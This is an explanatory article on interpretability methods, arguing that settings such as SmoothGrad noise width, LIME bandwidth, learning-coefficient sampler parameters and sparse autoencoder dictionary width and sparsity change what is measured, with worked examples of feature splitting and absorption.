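# When an Interpretability Tool's Settings Decide What Is Measured in a Neural Network

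## How a setting can choose the quantity instead of adding error

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Its tools turn the millions or billions of numbers inside a network into something a person can read, such as a score for each word of a prompt or a list of concepts. Nearly every tool has settings, which are values the analyst must choose before running it. Some settings affect how accurately the tool measures, just as the number of voters a pollster telephones affects the accuracy of a poll. Others, which people tend to mistake for the first kind, change what the tool measures, as rewording the pollster's question would, and the tool may measure the new quantity just as well. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts this dependence on measurement ahead of all its other principles, as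 "Principle 0". It says that before inferring any mechanism, researchers should ask how much of the interpretation comes from the way they measured.

### What the tools work on

A neural network computes in layers, each of which transforms a list of numbers and passes on the result. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) write this as $a^{(l)} = f^{(l)}(a^{(l-1)})$, where $a^{(0)}$ is the input, $f^{(l)}$ is the transformation at layer $l$, and the last list is the output. The numbers at a layer are its activations. A layer's $d$ activations form a vector, which is a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. A direction in that space mixes several neurons in fixed proportions. For example, if a direction combines 0.6 of the first neuron with 0.8 of the second, the activation vector (2, 1) has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1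 = 2 along it. Much interpretability work is a search for directions that track a recognisable concept because, as Hu and colleagues note, concepts do not always line up with single neurons.

Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine what each layer does, to lower the loss. The loss measures how badly the network performs, averaged over the training examples. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give how fast the loss changes when that parameter moves a little. Curvature is how fast those slopes change, so it is higher in a narrow valley of the loss than in a broad one. Attribution methods, which score the parts of an input by their influence on the output, often use the gradient of the output with respect to the input instead.

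The tools share a simple mathematical form. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) describes explanation methods as functions of functions. Such a method takes the network, sometimes along with a data distribution and one particular input, and returns a simpler object, often a vector, much as the mean or median reduces a dataset to a single number. Other tools fit this pattern well enough. A probe takes activations with labels and returns a classifier. A sparse autoencoder takes only activations and returns a dictionary of directions. An ablation experiment takes a network and one of its components, and returns the change in behaviour when the analyst replaces that component's activations.

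Bordt and colleagues observe that attribution methods disagree so widely about which features matter that the methods cannot all be formalising the same idea of importance. Their argument concerns different methods, but it also applies to a single method with a free setting. Such a method is a family of functions, one for each value of the setting, and nothing guarantees that any two of these functions summarise the same thing.

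### The limit test

Statisticians call the quantity that researchers want to estimate the estimand, and the procedure that approximates it from data an estimator. In *What Is Your Estimand?*, Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) urged sociologists to state the estimand precisely and then choose a method to fit it. Joshi and colleagues ask interpretability researchers to do something similar. Their running example is a language model that refuses some requests. A probe estimates how well one can read refusal from the activations, while an intervention estimates the change in refusals when someone alters those activations. Papers can use the same word, such as "mechanism" or "feature", for either quantity, which makes their results hard to compare.

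A single tool can measure different quantities depending on its settings. A tool's *target* is the quantity it would return with unlimited data, computation and repeated runs. A *target setting* changes that quantity, while an *estimation setting* changes only how closely the tool approximates it. We can tell which kind a setting is by holding it at one value and increasing the data, computation and number of runs until the answer stops changing, then repeating this at another value. If the two final answers differ, the setting is a target setting; otherwise, it is an estimation setting.

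A small example shows the test at work. Let

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x),$$

a steady rise with a fast ripple on top that repeats every 0.126 or so. An analyst wants the slope at 0, reads off the function at $-h$ and at $h$, and divides the difference by the distance $2h$. The sine terms at the two ends have opposite signs, so they add up in the difference, and the result is

$$\frac{f(h)-f(-h)}{2h} = 1 + \frac{0.1\sin(50h)}{h}.$$

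Suppose also that each reading of $f$ has random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the analyst averages $n$ readings at each end. The standard error of the slope is then $0.1/(h\sqrt{2n})$.

| Half-width $h$ | Slope with unlimited readings | Standard error, 100 readings per end | Standard error, 1,000,000 readings per end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.00 | 7.1 | 0.071 |
| 0.01 | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.0071 |
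| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.071 | 0.00071 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.0071 | 0.000071 |

Here $n$ is an estimation setting and $h$ is a target setting. Taking more readings makes the estimate in every row of the table more precise, but it doesn't make the rows converge. The narrowest window lies on the steep side of a single ripple and gives the local slope, which is what matters for the effect of a tiny nudge. The widest window spans about sixteen ripples, which nearly cancel, so it gives the overall trend. At intermediate widths the slope can change sign, as it does at $h = 0.09$, where it is about −0.09.

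When two studies disagree because of an estimation setting, at least one result is inaccurate, and more data or computation will make the results agree. If the disagreement comes from a target setting instead, both results can be correct, and researchers still have to decide which quantity answers their question.

Statisticians had already faced this issue when drawing smooth curves through noisy points. They usually assume there is one true curve, in which case a wide smoothing window introduces bias, a kind of error. Chaudhuri and Marron (2000), in *Scale Space View of Curve Estimation*, proposed to aim instead at the "true curves viewed at different scales of resolution", one for each window width. They proved that the smoothed estimates converge to this whole family of curves as data accumulate. An analyst who wants only the derivative at 0 can still take the older view and shrink $h$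 as the readings multiply, which makes $h$ an estimation setting for reaching the answer 6. So the limit test gives a definite result only once the analyst has said what grows or shrinks and what stays fixed.

### Settings that change the target and the noise together

Increasing the half-width $h$ a thousandfold changes the target from 6.00 to 0.97 and also cuts the noise by a factor of a thousand, as the table's standard errors show. With 100 readings per end, the narrow window gives answers that scatter around 6 with a standard error of 7, so a result of −2 or 13 would not be unusual. An analyst who sees this scatter, widens the window and gets a steady 0.97 on every repetition will probably conclude that the wide window has removed the error, and miss that it also measures a different quantity. At this sample size, the gap of 5 between the two targets is smaller than the narrow window's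 standard error. The gap reaches two standard errors at roughly 800 readings per end.

Attribution methods have settings of this kind. SmoothGrad scores input features by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the gradients at the noisy copies. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, explain that a network's gradient may fluctuate sharply at small scales, so its value at one point means less than its average nearby. They also bound the number of copies needed to come within a chosen error of the limit, the value the average approaches as copies are added. This bound grows with the inverse square of the error. The number of copies is thus an estimation setting, while the width of the noise, σ, is part of the definition of the limit. For the ripple function above, SmoothGrad's limit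 at 0 is $1 + 5e^{-1250\sigma^2}$, which is 5.99 at σ = 0.001, 4.03 at σ = 0.02 and 1.00 at σ = 1. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves in general that this limit becomes the plain gradient as σ goes to 0.

In the experiments of Agarwal and colleagues, smaller values of σ let the average converge with fewer copies, so σ has the opposite effect on noise from $h$. A broader view therefore doesn't always take less computation to estimate. Agarwal and colleagues also studied a simplified version of LIME, another attribution method, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs at the noisy copies instead of computing gradients. They proved that its limit is identical to SmoothGrad's at equal σ. Two quite different procedures can therefore share a target, even though changing σ within one procedure can change its target.

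The default form of LIME for tabular data is a harder case, and it is widely used. LIME perturbs the example, weights each perturbed copy by its closeness to the original, and fits a linear model whose coefficients serve as the explanation. A bandwidth sets how quickly the weights fall off with distance. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived a formula for the coefficients in the limit of many copies, and it depends on the bandwidth. All the coefficients go to zero as the bandwidth does, and they approach fixed values as it grows without limit. In between, they can change sign, so the bandwidth can determine whether a user reports that a feature raises or lowers the prediction. This happened to one of the first four coefficients when Garreau and von Luxburg ran the method 100 times on a model trained on wine data. The number of bins into which LIME divides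 each feature is also a target setting. For one linear function, going from four bins to five brought every coefficient close to zero.

Small bandwidths also need far more samples to give a stable answer. *OptiLIME* (2020) reports that as the kernel (the weighting window) widens, repeated runs agree better but the linear model fits the network's local behaviour worse. An analyst who tunes the width until the runs agree will therefore end up measuring a broader average without having decided to. To check whether narrow and wide answers differ because of noise or because of the width itself, the analyst can keep each width fixed and add samples. If the answers move closer together, noise was contributing to the difference.

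Variation across settings should be counted as error only for estimation settings, not for target settings. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which takes its title from a brain-scanning study that found apparent emotional responses in a dead fish, separates four ways for an interpretability result to fail. It counts variation across hyperparameters (another name for settings) as estimation error, along with variation across random seeds and datasets. Target settings fit better in the paper's definition of an interpretability task, which consists of the queries an explanation must answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and a measure of how far the explanation's answers are off. Once an analyst has fixed all three, finding the best explanation is an objective problem of inference, and a setting that alters any of them changes that problem.

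Settings are harder to classify when several incompatible explanations fit equally well, which is the usual situation according to the same paper. Repeated runs at a single setting can then keep disagreeing however much data they use, so disagreement between runs is not enough to identify a target setting. Even the choice of optimisation procedure may affect which of the equally good explanations a run returns. If that effect persists in the limit, the procedure counts as a target setting under the test, even if it looks like a technical detail.

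### A tool whose users already sort its settings

Researchers who estimate learning coefficients also distinguish settings that change which quantity is measured from settings that add error. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is defined using the region of parameter values near a trained network's solution whose loss exceeds the trained loss by at most a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the region's volume shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, and the exponent λ is the LLC. For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ parameters, the LLC is $d/2$, and directions in which the loss stays flat make it smaller.

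Nobody can measure that volume directly in a large network. Estimators instead run a sampler, a random walk that wanders near the trained parameters $w^*$, and record how much higher the loss is there on average. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives the distribution that the walk should follow as

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

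where $L_n$ is the loss on $n$ examples. The inverse temperature $n\beta$ weighs the loss against random noise, and the localisation strength γ pulls the walk back towards $w^*$. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average excess loss. Both settings stand inside the distribution, so even an endless and perfectly exact walk would give an average that depends on them. The size of each step, and the number of examples used to compute it, belong only to the rule for taking steps.

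In *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) list their settings under two headings that match this division. The "target-distribution" settings are the inverse temperature, the weight decay and γ. The "sampler" settings are the step size, the number of separate walks, the number of draws from each, and the number of early draws to discard. They write that γ "stabilizes runs but changes the target", which makes it another mixed case.

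Step size affects the error in an estimate without changing the true value. Larger steps add a bias that extra draws at the same step size do not remove, so an analyst who only lengthened the walk might mistake step size for a target setting. But the bias can be reduced with more computation, by taking smaller steps and more of them to cover the same ground, and with unlimited computation the step size can go to zero. *From Global to Local* (2025) could check estimates against true values for deep linear networks, because theory gives their LLC exactly. The relative error varied with step size, and two samplers that adapt their steps as they go stayed accurate over a wider range of step sizes.

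When the true value is unknown, analysts look for a plateau. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) swept the step size and the inverse temperature over a grid, looked for a range in which the estimate no longer depended on step size, and settled on a step size of 0.00005 with $n\beta = 30$ and γ = 0.01. This applies the limit test to step size alone. A plateau is decent evidence that the sampler has come close to its target at those values of $n\beta$ and γ, but it cannot justify the values, because another γ may produce a plateau at a different height.

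## Dictionary width in sparse autoencoders and the splitting of features

Before training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a network's activations, an analyst chooses how many directions its dictionary will hold. This number is the dictionary width. Researchers call each entry in the dictionary a latent, to distinguish it from any concepts the network itself may represent. Wider dictionaries reconstruct the activations better, but because of the SAE's loss function, they also replace some of the latents that a narrower dictionary contains. Width therefore affects more than how accurately and completely the dictionary lists the network's concepts, so the widest feasible dictionary is not necessarily the best.

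### Why extra latents displace old ones

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write an SAE as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $x$ is the network's activation vector and $f(x)$ has one number per latent, giving how strongly that latent is active. The function σ turns negative values into zeros, so most latents are inactive on any one input. The columns of $W^{\text{dec}}$ are the latents' directions, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ adds up the active ones. Training minimises

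$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x)),$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and $S$ is a sparsity penalty, either the number of active latents or the sum of their activations. With the sum, training has to hold every direction at length 1. Otherwise the SAE could lengthen its directions, shrink its activations to match, and pay a smaller penalty for the same output.

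Training favours whichever dictionary makes the two terms of this loss small with the latents available, and neither term depends on whether a latent matches a concept. Suppose a network represents a broad concept with three equally common varieties. Its activation vector is a shared direction of length 1 plus 0.5 along a direction specific to the variety. All four directions are at right angles to each other, and $b^{\text{dec}}$ is zero here and below. An SAE with one latent does best by pointing it at the average of the three varieties, which leaves a squared error of about 0.17. Three latents, one per variety, bring the error to zero with only one active at a time. Four latents, one for the shared part and three for the details, also bring it to zero, but two are active on every input and their activations sum to 1.5 instead of 1.12. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary without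 the broad latent. This replacement of a broad latent by several specific ones is called feature splitting.

Extra latents can also combine concepts that have nothing to do with each other. In an example that Leask and colleagues use, a network represents three colours and three shapes, and every input has one of each. Let the six directions be at right angles with length 1, and let all nine combinations be equally common. Each of these dictionaries then reconstructs every input exactly:

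| Dictionary | Latents | Average number active (L0) | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| The same six and "blue square" | 7 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| All nine combinations | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

A combined latent for blue squares is easy to build. The encoder adds the blue and square coordinates and subtracts 1, which gives 1 for a blue square, 0 for a blue circle or a red square, and −1 for a red circle. The saving in the middle row depends on the "blue" and "square" latents being inactive on blue squares, which researchers call absorption.

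Since every row has perfect reconstruction, the rows differ only in their penalty, which is lowest for the nine combinations once the dictionary is wide enough to hold them. More data would not change this, because it would not move the minimum of the loss. Width is therefore a target setting in this example, even though the network represents the same six things throughout. The number of combinations also grows much faster than the number of parts. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes need 30 latents as parts and 1,000 as combinations, so an SAE for a language model is unlikely to run out of combinations to represent with extra latents.

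### From a conjecture about true features to stitched dictionaries

Early researchers were more hopeful about splitting. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the 512 neurons of a very small language model. In the narrowest SAE, a single latent responded to base64, a way of writing binary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three base64 latents, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded to strings that decoded to ordinary text. The split also matched a difference in the model's predictions. After a digit, another digit was less likely, because the model would normally have received two digits in a row as a single unit of text.

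Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that narrower dictionaries cover roughly the same ground less specifically. On this view, width is closer to an estimation setting, and widening the dictionary is like narrowing the window used to estimate a curve's slope at one point. The choice of width would also matter less, because a narrow dictionary would be a usable summary of a wide one. But in the same paper, the researchers followed latents for mathematics and physics text from one width to the next and found that they merged as well as split, so the result was not a tree.

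A larger SAE can also represent concepts that a smaller one misses. Leask and colleagues recount a 2024 finding that a larger SAE trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for individual chemical elements that a smaller SAE did not represent. Rare concepts seem to need wide dictionaries. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) write in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* that SAEs learn concepts approximately in order of how often they occur in the data.

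Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, to measure how much of a wide dictionary is new and how much reworks a narrow one. The SAEs ranged in width from 768 to 98,304, had the same sparsity penalty, and averaged between 35 and 44 active latents. In a method called stitching, the researchers copy a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one and check the reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the narrow SAE lacked, and they call it novel. They call it a reconstruction latent if the error rises, because it duplicates information the narrow SAE already had. They can still add a reconstruction latent by removing the narrow SAE's latents that overlap with it.

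Trying every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues sort the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for directions that coincide and 0 for directions at right angles. A latent counts as novel if its similarity to every latent in the narrow SAE is below 0.7. This threshold is itself a setting, chosen because latents below it tended to reduce the error. The same reasoning gave them a threshold of 0.4 for two public SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B. A latent whose nearest neighbour has a similarity of 0.5 would therefore count as novel under the first threshold but as a reworking under the second.

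Some latents are novel at either threshold. The SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. When this latent was active, the narrow SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's error was 0.29 higher. Of the 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the narrow SAE, and adding the latents below the similarity threshold cut its error by almost 10%. The researchers could go step by step from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping the rest in groups. The swaps lowered the average number of active latents, as expected from the coloured shapes, and some of the incoming latents closely resembled several latents in the narrower SAE.

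That resemblance suggested that wide SAEs were storing combinations. To look for the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of the 49,152-latent SAE instead of on the network's activations. It had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active for each latent, and explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. The meta-SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity, and words starting with a capital E. The meta-latents for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities, whose connection to Android is less obvious. As a check, they gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

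### Unique, complete and atomic

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that its units cannot be divided further. They conclude that no single SAE width gives a canonical set. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist at all, so the paper does not show that networks have none.

When SAEs of the same width were compared in the paper's appendix, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the 0.7 threshold. Between widths of 1,536 and 768, about 57% did. Ordinary variation between SAEs is therefore much too small to explain the difference between widths, as one expects from a target setting. One could still say that the narrow and wide dictionaries are both correct descriptions of the same activations, in which case it is the descriptions that are not unique.

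The novel latents show that narrow SAEs are incomplete. This is compatible with the 2023 conjecture, which is about what happens as width grows without limit, and Leask and colleagues did not study the very wide SAEs that would test it. But combined with the result on atomicity, this result weakens the conjecture. Widening the dictionary adds missing concepts but also turns existing ones into combinations, so an SAE wide enough to be complete will probably be too wide to be atomic.

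The evidence against atomicity also depends on the width of the meta-SAE. A meta-SAE with 49,152 meta-latents could give every latent its own meta-latent and reproduce all the directions exactly, without decomposing any of them. The decompositions appear because the meta-SAE has only 2,304 meta-latents. It also leaves about 45% of the variance unexplained, so the meta-latents listed for "Einstein" don't fully account for it. The matching test is fairly easy too, since the word "scientist" might be enough to pick Einstein out from four random latents. A better argument for the decompositions is that the meta-latents closely resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When Leask and colleagues substituted those latents' directions into the meta-SAE and retrained its encoder, it performed only slightly worse.

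This doesn't settle whether the network has canonical units. In the coloured-shapes example it has six by construction, yet a nine-latent SAE still learns nine combinations. The activations alone can't reveal the mistake, because both dictionaries reconstruct them perfectly. Withholding blue squares from training could distinguish the two. An SAE that learned the other eight combinations could not reconstruct a blue square, because latents only add and each one would bring in a wrong colour or a wrong shape, whereas the six-latent dictionary could still reconstruct it. If a real network's response to new combinations could be predicted from their parts, that would be some evidence that it uses the parts.

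### Concepts that vary continuously

The examples so far treat each concept as either present or absent, but some concepts seem to form continuous surfaces, or manifolds. The days of the week, for example, lie around a circle in GPT-2's activations. Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a plain circle and found that the latents tile it, each covering an arc. If each point activates only the latent nearest in direction, then four latents leave an average squared error of 18% of the circle's squared radius, eight leave 5% and 24 leave 0.6%. The error keeps shrinking as latents are added, so there is no natural number to stop at, though in their experiments the loss levelled off after dozens of latents.

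It is hard to say what the "true features" of such a concept would be, because rotating all the arcs by the same amount gives an equally good dictionary. Even SAEs of equal width therefore need not agree. The 94% match would not necessarily reveal this, because a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, and with two sets of eight latents evenly spaced around a circle, every latent in one set is within 22.5 degrees of a latent in the other.

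Tiling also affects which other concepts the SAE finds. Michaud and colleagues treat training as dividing $N$ latents among concepts. Concept $i$ occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and with $n_i$ latents it contributes a loss of $n_i^{-\beta}$ each time it occurs. In the best allocation, adding a latent to any concept would reduce the total loss by the same amount, so $n_i$ is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$. When $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the most common concepts take up a fixed share of all the latents, and the number of concepts with at least one latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, an SAE ten times wider would find about 6.3 times as many concepts.

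The effect can be much more severe if only one concept behaves this way. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case with α = 0.5 in which the most frequent concept was a manifold and every other concept needed exactly one latent. For small β, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million latents all tiled the manifold.

The size of β depends on geometry. Halving the spacing of the tiles on a $d$-dimensional surface takes $2^d$ times as many latents and cuts the squared error to a quarter, so β is about $2/d$ in this simple picture and falls below 0.5 once $d$ exceeds 4. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, found a related pattern in trained SAEs. Using 844 public SAEs, they fitted the decline of reconstruction error with width separately for all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations helped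 predict how much extra width would reduce the error there, even after accounting for the layer's depth. On 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions governed the rate of improvement, and curvature governed the error that remained at the largest width. The Gemma fits are based on limited data, since most layers had SAEs of only two widths, and the researchers could estimate an error floor only at the few layers with three or more.

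It is still unclear whether real SAEs waste latents on this scale. Michaud and colleagues do not know how often concepts truly occur or what shape their manifolds have. They also found that when points varied in distance from the centre as well as in direction, their SAEs stopped tiling the manifold and the loss levelled off early. If manifolds in real networks vary in the same way, the problem may be minor.

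### Choosing a width, or keeping several

One sensible reply is that width is a choice of granularity and needs no single right answer. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing by the task. They also tested how well a single latent could detect known properties of text, such as the sentiment of Amazon reviews, and found that the relation between width and accuracy varied across datasets. Someone who wants a detector can accept this variation. Complete decomposition has also become less central as a goal. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team, which proposed the 2023 conjecture, has moved its priorities over the past year towards work with nearer-term uses in safety.

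A wider SAE can also sort the same inputs into different categories, not just finer ones. For example, a "blue square" latent falls within both "blue" and "square" rather than within a single broader latent. The merging that Bricken and colleagues saw is of the same kind. An analyst who wants the coarse view therefore can't always recover it by grouping the fine latents.

Matryoshka SAEs, which take their name from the nested Russian dolls, build the coarse view into training. Their latents have a fixed order, and the first block has to reconstruct the activations alone, as does each longer block that contains it. Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the loss as

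$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} c_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \lambda S(f(x)),$$

leaving out a term that keeps latents from falling permanently silent. Here $\hat{x}_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents, $\mathcal{M}$ is the list of widths and $c_m$ is the weight on each.

In the coloured-shapes example, suppose the first block has six latents, one for each colour and shape. These latents keep the same activations in the longer blocks, so "blue" and "square" already reconstruct a blue square without error. A combined latent would only add to the penalty, so the separate colour and shape latents remain however wide the full dictionary becomes. If the first block had nine latents, the combinations would fit in it, and the SAE could learn those instead. The nested design therefore keeps broad latents from splitting as the dictionary widens, but the result depends on the list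 of block widths.

Peter and Søgaard compared nested SAEs of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents with ordinary ones on Gemma 2 2B. The nested SAEs reconstructed the activations better at every width. However, ordinary SAEs cut down to their most important latents were more interpretable than the nested ones, which is a drawback for researchers who would use the nested design to interpret a model.

### Neurons as a dictionary nobody has to choose

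A more radical reply, which gained ground in late 2026, is to study the neurons themselves instead of a learned dictionary. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had abandoned neurons because it misread the evidence from early image models. Some neurons in those models seemed to mix unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, and researchers inferred that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, attributes the apparent mixing mostly to flaws in those models' design and to weak tools, and finds modern networks much easier to read.

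Neurons have an obvious advantage on two of the three requirements. The set is unique because everyone who examines a given network finds the same neurons. It is also complete for the layers that contain neurons, because each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the layer's output, with no reconstruction error. It doesn't cover the attention layers in between. The dispute is about whether neurons are atomic, or at least whether each has one intelligible role.

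Cammarata's preliminary estimate for the language model Qwen3-32B is that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job, and another 7% or so have two related jobs. Cammarata notes that the estimate depends on the weakest activation one counts and on what one regards as a single thing. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output, and found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. This neuron has two unrelated jobs if judged by what activates it, but only one if judged by its output.

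The neuron basis therefore removes the choice of width but leaves other choices. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the expert neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which are in the parts of the model that switch on selectively. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of them raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), pointed out that this leaves out a shared part of the model that is always on. When that part is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%. The reply also tested 23 models at the same allowed loss. In the Gemma 3 family, larger networks were sparser, with the share of neurons needed for each unit of text falling from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. They were also harder to read, because the number of neurons needed rose from about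 14,000 to 286,000.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Splitting also occurs among neurons. When Cammarata trained versions of one image model across a 300-fold range of sizes, the small ones had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and the large ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Here the width is that of the network itself and was fixed before the analysis, so having one general car neuron or several specific ones reflects a difference between networks.

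## Sparsity level and overlapping concepts in sparse autoencoders

In the coloured-shapes example, any colour could occur with any shape. Many concepts overlap less evenly. For example, every dog is an animal, but most animals are not dogs. When a network represents such a pair, the SAE's loss favours latents that don't quite match the concepts. The kind of mismatch depends on the dictionary width and on L0, the average number of active latents. The analyst sets L0 directly or through the weight λ on the sparsity penalty.

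### When one concept implies another

Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two perpendicular directions of length 1. Dogs appear in 5% of inputs and produce the activation vector animal + dog. Other animals appear in 20% of inputs and produce animal alone. The remaining inputs produce the zero vector. The SAE's penalty is a small multiple of the sum of its activations, and its directions have length 1.

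An SAE with two latents could devote one to each concept. Both would then be active on a dog, with activations that sum to 2. This sum, and therefore the sparsity penalty, is lower if the first latent keeps its direction and the second points halfway between the two concepts. The second latent can then reconstruct a dog by itself, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The encoder keeps the first latent inactive on a dog by subtracting the dog coordinate from the animal coordinate, which gives 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. No dictionary with perfect reconstruction can have a lower penalty, because activations along directions of length 1 can't sum to less than the length of the vector they reconstruct.

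This is another case of absorption, because the SAE now has a latent that looks like "animal" but is inactive on dogs. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named the effect and proved that the penalty falls as the dog latent takes over a larger share δ of the animal direction. The proof lets the dog latent's direction grow longer, but the conclusion also holds when its length is fixed at 1. The activations on a dog then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 to 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1.

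If an SAE has only one latent and it points exactly at "animal", every dog leaves a squared error of 1. Tilting the latent slightly towards "dog" reduces the error on dogs by more than it increases the error on other animals, and the total error is lowest at 0.97 of "animal" with 0.23 of "dog". Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this mixing "hedging". They trained a one-latent SAE on concepts with the same frequencies, and its dog component was about a quarter of its animal component, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24.

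| Dictionary | General latent on other animals | General latent on dogs | Average squared error | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, hedging | 0.97 | 1.20 | 0.038 | 0.25 |
| Two latents, one per concept | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Two latents, absorption | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

Which effect occurs depends on the dictionary's width. The general latent is most active on dogs when it is the only latent, but inactive on them when a second is added. The dictionary that matches the concepts never has the lowest training loss.

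A wide enough SAE can do better when two concepts often occur together but neither implies the other. In the toy models of *Feature Hedging*, SAEs with a latent for each concept learned moderately correlated concepts correctly, while SAEs with only one latent mixed them. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the single latent contained a negative amount of the second concept. A stronger sparsity penalty removed the positive mixing in one case but not the negative mixing, which doesn't make the latent active more often.

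### Evidence from language models

To look for absorption in a real network, researchers need a concept whose correct label they know, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They prompted Gemma 2 2B with examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the word itself. They then found the latent closest to each probe in SAEs from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. Each SAE had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and none classified letters as well as the probes.

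One latent in layer 3 seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect classifier, was 0.81. But on "short", which the model could spell, it was inactive and a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. The direction of this second latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting its activation to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S. This ablation had no significant effect if the researchers first removed the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe.

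Wider SAEs and SAEs with lower L0 showed more absorption, as expected from the loss. The measured rates are probably too low, because the researchers counted a case only when one absorbing latent had a much larger effect than any other and the letter latents were completely inactive. They also couldn't measure past layer 17, where the model has already moved the letter information to a later position in the prompt.

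This is good evidence about a real network because both the labels and the effect on spelling come from outside the SAE. But it assumes that the network uses one direction for "starts with S", and a probe would find a direction for any label it could learn, even one the network doesn't use. The test that removed the probe direction supports the assumption, at least for "short".

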